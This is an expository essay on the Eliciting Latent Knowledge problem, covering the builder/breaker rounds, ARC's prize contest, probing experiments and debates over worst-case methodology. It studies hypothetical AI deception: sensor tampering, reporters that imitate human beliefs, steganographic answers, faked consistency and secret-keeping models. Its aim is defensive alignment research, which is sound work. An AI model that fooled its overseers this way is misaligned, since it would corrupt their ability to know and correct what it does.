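To win, the breaker needs the human simulator's computation to stay small. It would if exact inference in the human net were feasible, but Christiano and colleagues call this implausible because the real world is full of exponentially hard inference problems. For example, an observer might need to work out what an encrypted message says. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion per second.

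The breaker falls back on a weaker claim, that the training questions may not require any such feats. The human simulator can get a perfect score without breaking codes if no question requires it, and the direct translator probably couldn't answer a question that depends on breaking a code either. This is still a plausible failure story for the strategy as the builder stated it. The obvious repair is to find training questions that are very hard to answer by human-style inference but easy for a reporter that can look up what happened. The builder would also have to show that no other shortcut saves the human simulator more time.

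Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample offers "much more hope" than all the previous ones, and they can't rule out a clever dataset that would make the strategy work. Even if the fastest reporter weren't honest, they think the hardest part of the problem would be over if it used direct translation as one of its tools, since researchers could then try to extract that tool.

A related penalty depends on when the predictor computes the information the reporter uses. The predictor computes the predicted video last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspicious. The builder gives the reporter only the predictor's inputs and random numbers, so the reporter must recompute anything else it uses and is penalized for the time this takes.

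Suppose the predictor works through 100 minutes of events in order, using one unit of computation per minute. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera at minute 10 and takes the diamond at minute 40. At minute 90 the screen tears, and anyone watching can see that the diamond is gone. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone after 40 units. The human simulator has to continue to minute 90 to learn whether people will notice, so it uses more than twice as much computation.

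The breaker then describes a more careful robber, who makes sure that the fake will never tear and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At minute 10 it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not that he will take it. A bad reporter can look for an argument that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is, and stop as soon as it finds either. It stops at minute 10 and says that the diamond is safe. The AI might also fake the picture in this way, because the reporter won't mention this kind of tampering.

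For training to produce this reporter, the shortcut has to save time on some training questions and still give the right answer. Christiano and colleagues say the reporter can learn the shortcut in training if it ever helps, but they don't estimate how often it would.

This bad reporter contains something like direct translation, because among other things it looks for an argument that the diamond really is safe. Christiano and colleagues hope to use this by having people play the same game with AI help, using imitative generalization to learn the useful tricks as separate pieces. When people wanted honest answers, they would use the translator and ignore the shortcuts. The researchers find it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve these penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to have this structure.

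### A penalty on working with too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To decide whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged the predictor's net, this test would give meaningless answers. The human simulator needs only the variables that represent the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The builder therefore penalises a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it would work with.

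The idea is that a translator's parameters can also help specify the predictor. Given the human model, a list of how human concepts correspond to the predictor's variables contains a lot of information about the predictor. Specifying both together might then take hardly more parameters than specifying the predictor alone. In practice, the builder would estimate how many predictors are compatible with the reporter by searching for a simpler predictor for which the reporter's answers look just as sensible.

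The breaker's reply is a human simulator that has memorised what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks a random detail of the predictor and outputs nonsense if the detail is wrong. It works with only one predictor, so it gets the best possible score on the new penalty, and the checks take hardly any time.

But memorising the predictor takes parameters. In the earlier example with 10¹² variables, the translator needed a billion parameters and the human simulator 10 million. If describing the predictor takes 100 billion parameters, the cheating reporter needs more than 100 billion, which strongly favours the translator. If the same 10¹² variables follow a few simple laws that take only 10,000 parameters to write down, the cheating reporter needs about 10 million and is favoured instead.

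The breaker needs a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe. Christiano and colleagues say this seems possible, citing low-level physics, in which vast numbers of atoms obey the same laws. The Game of Life is another example, since three rules govern every cell. But they note that the AI also has to know how the atoms start out, including which arrangements make up people, and that information can't be simple. They respond that both reporters capture the part of the predictor that describes people equally well, so this part amounts to "treading water" and the rest still decides the result. They don't think this penalty can solve the problem, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

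The breaker wins this round by relying on a kind of world that Christiano and colleagues earlier called unlikely, and in which they expected a suitable regularizer to find the right translation fairly easily. Elsewhere they say that the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they describe as apparently the typical case, so by their own account the breaker's case is untypical.

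### A penalty on inconsistent answers

All the strategies so far evaluate the reporter on one situation at a time. The builder's last idea is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations. If two situations have nearly identical actions and footage, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see the tampering, the reporter may be a human simulator.

Some signs are subtler. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and some unremarkable feature of the AI's actions, X, helps corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor correctly assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to the vault stopping the robber, so there is about a 50 percent chance that the diamond will look safe. People can notice X but don't know what it does, and they think tampering and the vault stopping the robber each have a 1 percent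 chance.

The direct translator reports the predictor's figures, including a chance of about 0.5 percent that tampering and a successful defence both happen, which is what we should expect if they are independent. The human simulator takes the predictor's 50 percent chance of safe-looking footage and splits it between the two explanations as a person would, reporting a 25 percent chance of tampering and a 25 percent chance of a successful defence. If those were independent, both would happen about 6 percent of the time, but the human simulator reports a chance below 1 percent, because someone who sees safe-looking footage needs only one explanation for it. The builder can penalise this sort of unexplained correlation.

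The builder hopes that a reporter that is making things up will have to consider exponentially many other situations to keep its answers consistent. Answering honestly might then be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation. Something similar happens in interactive proofs, where a checker with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover. Two provers that can't communicate can convince the checker of many more truths than one prover can, because if they lie, they have to keep their stories consistent without knowing what the other has been asked.

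The breaker's reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, then looks for correlations that the penalty is likely to detect and adjusts its answers to hide them. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong. It could do this by running the predictor many times, but that would be slow, so the breaker gives it a third model that is only a little better than the human model. If the human net has size M, this third model might have size 2M and the predictor's net 10¹² × M. Running the third model a million times would take about 2 million × M computation. If the direct translator had to look at even a thousandth of the predictor's net, it would need 10⁹ × M, or 500 times as much.

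Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. They think there are probably worlds in which a reporter can find it quickly. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large speed advantage. Their cheating reporter is only a sketch, and they would want to write it out precisely before relying on it. It may look more consistent than the direct translator because it can overcorrect, and they have very little idea whether that would be fatal to this kind of strategy.

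### One verdict, several standards

| Strategy | What the breaker has to claim | How confident Christiano and colleagues are |
|---|---|---|
| A human operator labels their own tampering | The reporter treats an attack beyond human knowledge as luck | They find this very plausible, though luck isn't the likeliest explanation |
| AI assistants improve human understanding | Gradient descent learns some things much more cheaply than science | It looks plausible on the surface, and they see no way to refute it |
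| People adopt the best Bayes net | The best net drops or changes familiar concepts | The physics version is not very likely, and the messy version worries them most |
| Penalise complexity | Translation becomes more complex than a human model | The main example is unrealistic, but the general claim is plausible |
| Penalise computation time | The training questions don't need very hard inference | Exact inference is implausible, and better questions might save the strategy |
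| Penalise reading late variables | People's beliefs are sometimes predictable before the truth is | They offer no estimate, and hope to build on the strategy |
| Penalise working with many predictors | The predictor is huge but simple to describe | It seems possible, but the question isn't completely settled |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | A quick way of faking consistency exists | The argument is very far from watertight |

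The breaker's winning claims have different amounts of support. In the round about science, the claim stands because nobody has an argument against it. In the round about computation time, Christiano and colleagues had an argument against the breaker's first claim, but the strategy lost to a weaker claim that the builder might be able to answer by changing the data. In the last round, they suspect the breaker is right but admit they could easily be wrong. All eight strategies count as failures in the game, but the later ones failed mainly because the builder couldn't yet show that they work.

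Christiano and colleagues concluded that the builder had made progress in these rounds, although the verdicts alone suggest otherwise. They had first thought that the core of the problem was to find any loss function that prefers the direct translator. After these rounds, they believed that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that there was any fundamental difficulty. If there was one, they didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured it. Christiano put the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

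The strategies that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents as most exciting had no clear counterexamples, but they were more complex and less concrete than the eight that failed. One of them depends on identifying the "reasons" why a reporter's answers are consistent, and the paper states that it can't yet define a reason. A breaker can't easily attack a strategy until the builder has specified it, so the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence in its favour.

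Christiano and colleagues would still use the failed strategies. If someone gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm when the others don't is probably the one that isn't copying human judgement, as long as nobody has trained it to raise alarms or to be different for its own sake. They think it plausible that this would work for ontology identification in practice, but expect that it would almost certainly break down for large models that learn or plan internally. They are unsure whether ontology identification makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining problem.

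## The ELK prize contest and later experiments

In the ELK report, the same researchers proposed the strategies and broke them. In early 2022, ARC offered money to outsiders who would take the builder's role. ARC remained the breaker and judged who had won.

### The terms and the results

ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy and accepted entries until mid-February. A strategy could win without solving ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample ARC had published, so that the breaker would have to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. ARC reserved the $50,000 prize for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

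The contest was harder than the game in the report, where the breaker could answer each strategy with a different world. Contestants had to handle the difficult features from all those rounds in one world, where there may also be no way to find out that the AI has tampered with its cameras. But ARC left one possibility open, that a contestant might find a trick for generating questions that force the human simulator to do hard inference.

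*Prizes for ELK proposals* also describes a general strategy for the breaker, called "get what you train for". Whatever loss function the builder proposes, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its outputs to minimise that loss. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the proposal works even if it does. ARC suspected that better data would never be enough, and it held proposals based only on a model's behaviour to a higher standard.

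Contestants could make the reporter more expensive to train, but they had to leave the predictor alone. If training the reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another tenth of the predictor's cost. One contestant suggested rewarding the predictor for thinking in concepts that people could recognise. The reply in the contest's comments was that the best predictor might think in incomprehensible concepts, so a developer who insisted on familiar ones would lose to one who didn't.

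According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals over the whole contest and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

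None of the proposals solved ELK. ARC sorted about 90 percent of them into families and gave a counterexample to each of the main ones. It was pleased by the quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It also admitted to making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. So a prize shows only that ARC thought the proposal needed a new counterexample, not that the proposal was promising. Holden Karnofsky, who also entered, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC to hire.

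### More sensors

One way to catch an AI that fakes its camera footage is to check something other than the camera. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered several ideas of this kind in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. It had also given small prizes to four people who made proposals before the contest opened.

Developers could install a second set of sensors, never train the AI to predict them, and show their readings to the people who answer the training questions. The reporter could still learn to predict all the readings and say what a person who saw them would conclude. If the AI needs little computation to locate the extra sensors, this takes little more computation than it would without them.

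The developers could instead train a model to predict the reading of any sensor they describe, and ask it about thousands of sensors they never built. But every sensor described in training really existed. If the model detects that a sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a strange entry someone typed into the dataset, and predict the reading that would follow from that.

Even perfect predictions might not help. The AI could have covertly built tiny machines that take apart the objects in the vault and replace them with copies. If a visitor broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of a cracking shell and produce a yolk in time. ARC offers this as an extreme case and thinks a more realistic AI would search for sensors and tamper with any it found.

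Another proposal is to have a second AI design an experiment that would expose the tampering. But the second AI could tamper with the sensors itself and present the result as a discovery. The builder might hope that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new evidence, and judge a state suspicious if a short sequence of actions makes it look that way. ARC replies that an AI could tamper for so long that exposing it would take more steps than a fresh fake, which would make the most corrupted state look the safest. In this reply, 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo, so 200 steps of tampering take only 10 to expose. ARC's example uses 1,100 steps, which take 100 to undo. If a fresh fake takes 200 steps, the AI would need to tamper for more than 2,100, but nothing in the story limits how long it can spend.

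The builder could also look for plans that resemble visible tampering. A plan that puts a perfect image on the screen should be nearly the same as one that puts an absurd image there, which people would notice. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first commits to a hash, a short code computed from its next 50,000 actions, and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if it departs from those actions. If someone changes action 34,279, the AI stops and no tampering occurs, so small changes to the covert plan don't produce visible tampering.

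ARC claimed only that these failures were possible. It thought it would be interesting to look for the most probable failures and estimate their probability, but said this was "definitely not what I'm doing here". The builder had to show that the tiny machines were impossible.

### Rewarding informative answers

The largest family of prizewinning proposals started from the fact that the human simulator cannot distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake. The simulator's answers therefore vary less than the direct translator's, and the builder could reward reporters whose answers vary more.

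A bad reporter can vary its answers without basing them on what is true. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, and picks one using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers then change whenever the predictor's state does.

The builder can instead ask for useful variation. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward when the second AI does well. Random answers would now help much less, because it may be very hard to work backwards from them.

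The breaker's next reply is steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. A reporter that can phrase each answer in eight ways can hide three bits in it, since 2³ = 8. It can also use questions whose answers people don't know. Suppose it is asked ten such yes-or-no questions, and each has a 90% chance that the true answer is "no". Honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 4.7 bits in total. A reporter that answers arbitrarily, using a code that the second AI has learned, can send 10 bits.

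Contestants responded to this by limiting the possible answers and penalising inconsistent ones. ARC then had to suppose that some facts remain only loosely connected to everything else, so that a reporter can choose them freely. Its simplest example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can easily avoid such questions, but in cases that involve tampering there will always be facts that the footage doesn't settle, including whether any tampering took place.

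ARC treated the two replies differently when it awarded money. Hidden messages in the phrasing are "essentially always available", so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed because of them. ARC could break the better versions only by assuming that a reporter could efficiently encode information in its choice of a possible world. It called this a substantive additional pessimistic assumption and paid prizes to the people whose proposals required it. Both replies would count as wins for the breaker in the ELK game, but the awards also roughly indicate how strong an assumption each reply needed.

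### Continuity, interventions and sequences

Sam Marks won $20,000 for proposing that the reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then try again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

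It is hard to define a small change in the world. If the builder measures it by changes in the predictor's internal state, the breaker can describe a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. When the predictor inserts the word "not" into one of them, its state hardly changes, but the world it describes may change completely. The direct translator's answers then change more abruptly than the human simulator's. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoided the problem.

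Demski proposed testing the reporter by changing its answers. The builder picks a question and a different answer to it, then makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give that answer. They then rerun the rest of the predictor's computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense together.

In ARC's counterexample, the reporter monitors one fixed part of the computation as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter imitates a human. When someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a hypothetical case and answers as a human would if told to suppose that case. The smallest change that produces the new answer is then to write that description into the signal in code, so the test selects that change and the reporter passes. It's hard to believe that gradient descent would find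 this arrangement by chance, but the proposed loss would reward it.

A third proposal trains a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and updates the reporter at each step. With a simple enough predictor, honesty may be the easiest policy. After that, a small update is enough to keep the reporter honest, while switching to imitation would take a large one. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest.

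ARC replies that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting. The predictor could change smoothly, giving the new method very little weight at first and averaging its results with those of the old one. But an honest reporter would have to translate the new method as soon as it was used, so the complexity of honesty would jump. If that translation takes a billion extra parameters and imitating a human takes 10 million, the simplest update is for the reporter to stay honest about the old method and imitate a human wherever the predictor uses the new one.

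### Where ARC's reply was weakest

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous contestant called P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A separate model discards as much of the state as it can while keeping what is needed to answer a large set of questions. The builder hopes this removes the details a reporter would need to guess what people will believe.

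ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates a human, including human mistakes. It predicts how likely a person would think each possible set of answers is, and gives the likeliest sets the shortest codes. These codes can be shorter than any that would help an honest reporter, because they leave out information that means nothing to people.

The simplest way to build this code is to list every possible world, but 100 independent yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 10³⁰. ARC says it isn't clear that the counterexample is computationally feasible, and that the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. In some settings the best code can be approximated with little computation, but supposing that this is always possible is a further pessimistic assumption. ARC expected the best compressor in practice to translate honestly in some places and imitate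 humans in others.

This family of proposals came closer to surviving than any other in the results. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues did not let the breaker assume exact inference in the human's net, because they thought it implausible. Here ARC allowed a similar assumption, with a warning. A stricter judge could have ruled that the breaker's story was not yet precise enough, and asked for a compressor that needs little compute before calling the proposal broken.

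### Contestants who disputed the counterexamples

One of the four early prize winners rejected the story about the tiny machines. He argued that there are only so many kinds of physical signal to measure, so developers could cover them with AI help, and that some tiny sensor would notice the machines before they had all become active. He wanted a specific example of tampering that no small combination of futuristic sensors could detect, but under ARC's rules he had to show that none exists. His argument is the right kind to show this, since it is about every possible sensor, but it relies on his being unable to think of an exception.

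Another reader questioned the cheating reporter that fakes consistency using a model only twice the size of the human's. He didn't see why such a small model would detect most of the errors that a predictor a trillion times larger could detect. A respondent answered that the larger predictor isn't that much better at predicting, and that the errors most likely to look suspicious are large ones, which even a model slightly better than the human's should detect. Asked what would happen if someone designed a check on which the honest reporter always scored best, the respondent said it wouldn't be clear that the counterexample could be extended, though he suspected it could.

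In *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, a pseudonymous contestant made a more general complaint. He found it hard to tell which assumptions he could make, because the ELK report seems to forbid assumptions about how the AI works and then reasons about Bayes nets. He thought a breaker has to say at some point "we are defending against an AI that is built like X", because otherwise the breaker can dismiss any solution.

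ARC's rules partly address his objection. ARC told contestants who proposed a regularizer to have in mind at least one concrete case, with all the listed features, in which the regularizer favors the direct translator. The builder therefore always had a definite case to work on. But even if the proposal worked in that case, a breaker could move to another kind of AI, as ARC did with the predictor that stores sentences.

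The comments under the contest show how little support a failure story needed to count as plausible. One contestant suggested training the reporter on a series of evaluators of increasing ability and punishing it for deceiving the weak ones. The reply was that the reporter might jump straight to imitating the best evaluator. When he asked how it could learn to do that without having encountered one, the person defending ARC's position said that in the worst-case game she could suppose that gradient descent finds this ability more easily than honesty. She often pictured training as drawing programs at random from a giant barrel and keeping the first that gets a perfect score. She knew that gradient descent is different, but thought the builder had to argue that it would never find the bad program.

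### Looking for knowledge inside language models

After the contest, researchers began to test related ideas on real language models, where they can study what a particular reporter does rather than what one could do. They mostly use probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) and output a judgement such as "true" or "false".

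Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it any correct answers. They took a yes-or-no question and wrote it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to one. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4 percent more accurate than asking the models directly. It was attractive for ELK because nobody labels the training data, so a probe can't learn human mistakes from the labels.

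It can learn other things. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), a group that included Shah, proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that features with nothing to do with truth can satisfy this loss perfectly. Take any feature h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question mentions a banana. Let the probe output p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then:

loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0 = 0

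The loss is zero whatever h is. It is therefore the same when h is the correct answer as when h is what some person would say, in which case the probe reports that person's opinion instead of the truth. The loss in the ELK report's first counterexample didn't distinguish these cases either.

They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added a distracting word to some prompts, the probe could end up detecting that word, and when they added a character's opinion, it could end up reporting that opinion. They concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, and expected later unsupervised methods to have trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. For this kind of training, the breaker can therefore point to a bad probe that experimenters have observed instead of arguing that one is possible.

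Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. This let them train probes on correct labels in contexts where the model was truthful, then test whether the probes generalised to contexts where it gave wrong answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" measures success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the AUROC gap between the truthful contexts and the untruthful ones, which mention Bob, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it had trained on. For example, if a model's own answers scored 0.95 without Bob and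 0.35 with him, the probe would score about 0.88 in Bob's contexts, or about 0.80 on the harder questions.

A simple probe could mostly find the correct answer in the model's activations even when the model gave the wrong one. This is encouraging for a builder. But the experimenters had planted the errors in models that could already answer correctly, and people knew the answers to the hard questions. The ELK story is about facts that people can't check and that the model may represent in concepts people don't share. A probe trained on easy questions may not find those facts.

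Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. One family replies as if the user is female but claims not to know the user's gender when asked. The researchers then gave a second language model various tools and scored each tool by whether that model could guess the secret. Prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the secret-keeping model's reply and lets it continue, was among the most effective. Tools that read the secret-keeping model's internal state also helped.

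The secrets in this experiment are short and easy to state in English, and the experimenters can score the results because they know the secrets in advance. Any experiment on eliciting knowledge has the same limitation, since someone must know the truth to measure whether a method recovers it. The cases that researchers can score are therefore mostly ones where people didn't need the method. Experimenters can partly get around this by hiding the answers from the people who train the probe, as Mallen and colleagues do with their harder questions.

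### What would refute a failure story

If a later team trained a probe that recovered the truth every time, on every model they tried, this wouldn't refute the failure story about the human simulator. The breaker never claimed that the bad reporter was likely or that today's models would contain one. After the experiment, K (the judge's knowledge of the world and of training) would include the fact that certain models, trained in a certain way, produced honest reporters. That fact is consistent with the breaker's world, in which a larger model with stranger concepts produces a dishonest one.

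To refute the story, the builder needs a reason why training can't select the bad reporter. That could be a contradiction like the one in Christiano's atom story or, for the complexity penalty, an argument that an honest translator is always simpler than a human simulator.

Experiments can contribute to such an argument if they measure something that the story depends on. In the earlier example, the translator needs one parameter for every thousand variables in the predictor's net, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter beyond ten billion variables. If researchers test nets of 10⁷, 10⁸ and 10⁹ variables and get honest reporters each time, the results are consistent with the breaker's story. A more useful experiment would measure the translator's size in each net. If it came to 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million parameters, the translator would be growing as the breaker said, and the builder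 should worry even though every reporter was honest. If it stayed at 10,000, the breaker would have to explain why it would grow in larger nets.

A breaker who learns that the translator has stayed the same size can claim that it will start to grow at 10¹² variables, and after the next experiment, at 10¹⁵. ARC's story about a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting lets the breaker do this indefinitely, since any record of honest reporters is compatible with a new method that hasn't appeared yet. Each revised story is still consistent with K. But if the breaker can revise the story after every result, it no longer contains any claim about training that researchers could check, and it becomes close to Shah's template, in which something goes wrong in a circumstance nobody has thought of.

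A breaker can avoid this by saying in advance which measurement would count against the story. For example, in the round about AI assistants, the breaker claims that science takes much more computation than gradient descent. Researchers could compare the two on problems such as protein folding, and a breaker who relies on the claim should accept that a small and steady ratio would weaken it. A similar test could apply to the claim that a translator grows with the predictor. It is harder to think of a measurement that would count against a story about messy concepts that people have no words for, and there the builder has the better case for demanding more detail before giving up a strategy that keeps working.

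Builders can misuse experiments too. The contestant who complained about unstated assumptions also warned ARC about overfitting in the research process. If researchers keep changing the loss function and discard every AI that appears to misbehave, they may select for one that misbehaves where they aren't looking. Ten successful probes are weaker evidence if the team discarded ninety others after checking them against the same questions. The result would be stronger if the team settled on its method before testing it on models that another group had trained to hide something.

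## Should an unlikely story be able to rule out a proposal?

A builder loses to one plausible story about a larger model, even if the reporter has answered honestly on every model so far and both players think the story is unlikely. Engineers, by contrast, usually estimate how often a bridge or an engine will fail and how much harm the failure would do, and sometimes they accept the risk.

### The case for the rule

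Christiano wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out. He grants that this is a much higher bar, and that perhaps no method can meet it. But he thinks it could be easier to aim at in some ways. His reasons, together with one from the ELK report, make an argument with four premises:

1. It is often quicker to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to work out how the algorithm would behave in practice.
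2. Researchers can spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, because the algorithm has to work in those too.
3. An algorithm that survives has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.
4. A strategy that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, and clear warnings may come too late for anyone to develop another.

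Rejecting strategies quickly helps only if the rejections are mostly right. Suppose researchers have a hundred strategies, of which ten would work in practice and one of those ten would work in every plausible world. Good breakers will reject the ninety bad strategies, but they will also reject nine that would have worked. Christiano and colleagues accept this loss because they think that looking for a strategy that works in every plausible world greatly narrows the search, provided one exists. If none exists, the breakers will reject all ten good strategies and the researchers will have nothing to replace them.

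Christiano's confidence in toy cases comes partly from the history of machine learning. Modern systems largely use simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well, so he thinks a method for alignment might be equally simple. This somewhat supports starting with simple methods. But other simple algorithms also looked good on paper and scaled badly, and people needed experiments to tell which ones would scale.

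Many people tell Christiano that the third premise describes an impossible task, since any algorithm will surely be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. He puts the chance that the task is possible at about 50 percent, based on what he calls "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of them is that in theoretical computer science and mathematics, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Even for P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, theorists have results about why it is so hard to settle. The comparison depends on how closely alignment resembles problems with exact statements, and Christiano concedes that alignment has no exact statement yet.

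The search could be useful even if it fails. Christiano and colleagues expect it to give practitioners a list of strategies to fall back on and to help them decide what to measure to notice a method breaking down. Christiano thinks there may be a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter, so he wants people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

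The fourth premise is about time. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expect alignment to go well usually hold one of two beliefs. Some think ELK will be easy, perhaps because the baseline strategy will generalise the way its builder hopes. Others think developers can make do with weaker AIs, whose work people can break into parts they understand, until those AIs help them find something better. Christiano and colleagues don't try to refute either belief, but they want a method that would still work if both were false, especially if AI progress is fast or governments and companies fail to coordinate.

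Christiano has also become fairly hopeful about early warnings. In December 2022, he said that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking (an AI earning high scores in ways its developers didn't intend) in the lab before it became catastrophic. If deceptive alignment (an AI behaving well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later) turns out to be a real problem, he gave better than even odds that they could do the same for it. If he is right, people will often have time to respond to a failure that no breaker predicted.

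Late warnings would justify taking unlikely stories seriously, but not ignoring their probability. If nobody can repair a failure once it starts, the expected loss from a story is its probability multiplied by the damage. When the damage is human extinction, a story with a one in a thousand chance deserves a great deal of work, but one with a one in a billion chance deserves a million times less. So someone who cared only about late warnings would rank stories by probability. The case for letting any plausible story rule out a proposal has to come from the first three premises, which are about how to do research efficiently.

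### How strange a story may be

Yudkowsky had already defended the use of predicted failures in *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a page on the wiki Arbital. He is concerned with AIs that behave well until they reach some level of ability and then behave worse. The AI may not have planned the change, so researchers might find nothing wrong even if they could read all its earlier thoughts, and they have to predict the problem instead. People have argued that many such changes could happen. Yudkowsky's argument holds if even one of them is real, because researchers who waited to find it by experiment would find it too late.

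This is a good argument for looking ahead, but it doesn't show how probable a difficulty must be to defeat a proposal. Yudkowsky's examples of success are cases where people can "strongly foresee" a difficulty that less careful people have missed. He hoped researchers would agree on enough obvious difficulties that anyone who claimed alignment would be easy would have to explain why the consensus was wrong, or lose respect. That plan depends on difficulties that most experts find convincing, so a story about an AI that simulates the world below the level of human concepts would not help much.

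Yudkowsky knew of no real arguments against his method in the literature, though he expected someone to call it too pessimistic or out of touch with reality. A commenter on the Arbital page raised a different weakness, that no one had explicitly modelled many of the predicted problems. For example, researchers worried that an AI might reason badly about itself, but no one had described a level of ability at which this would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would be an argument that the problem is critical and would help establish exactly what it is. Christiano's requirement that a breaker supply a mechanism addresses the same weakness.

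In a footnote comparing the two methods, Christiano and colleagues say they are more interested in the day-to-day process of producing research than in the philosophy behind it, and they don't claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. This fits their greater tolerance for weird stories. Yudkowsky is warning people that they will probably walk into a disaster, so an improbable story would weaken his case. Christiano and colleagues are recommending a way of working, so they can reject a strategy because of an improbable story without claiming that the strategy would be dangerous in practice.

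In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates different reasons for assuming the worst, which he had been conflating and thinks people often conflate. How much a story's probability matters depends on the reason.

The low probability of a failure matters least when something is searching for it. If an unaligned AI proposes plans and ten smart people check them for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a plan whose danger they miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible plans are like this, but that doesn't protect the people checking, because the AI is looking for those plans.

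Training is different, since gradient descent is not trying to produce a treacherous model. Some researchers expect treacherous models because they think most of the models that training could find are misaligned. Shlegeris says that if half of those models were aligned, we would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. So if rare bad models could get through training, the risk depends on how rare they are.

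Another reason cryptographers assume the worst is that doing so is simple and loses no generality. They design systems as if someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, and a system that keeps messages private under that assumption will also keep them private when nobody is listening. Alignment researchers do something similar when they develop a training method on the assumption that they have no tools for seeing inside a network. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't need them.

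People may also work on bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, P, depends on how far progress on alignment, x, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − d))

A little extra progress then raises P at the rate P(1 − P). This rate is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 percent and about 0.01 when it is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50 percent. Someone who thinks alignment will probably go well should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, and a pessimist should work on scenarios better than they expect.

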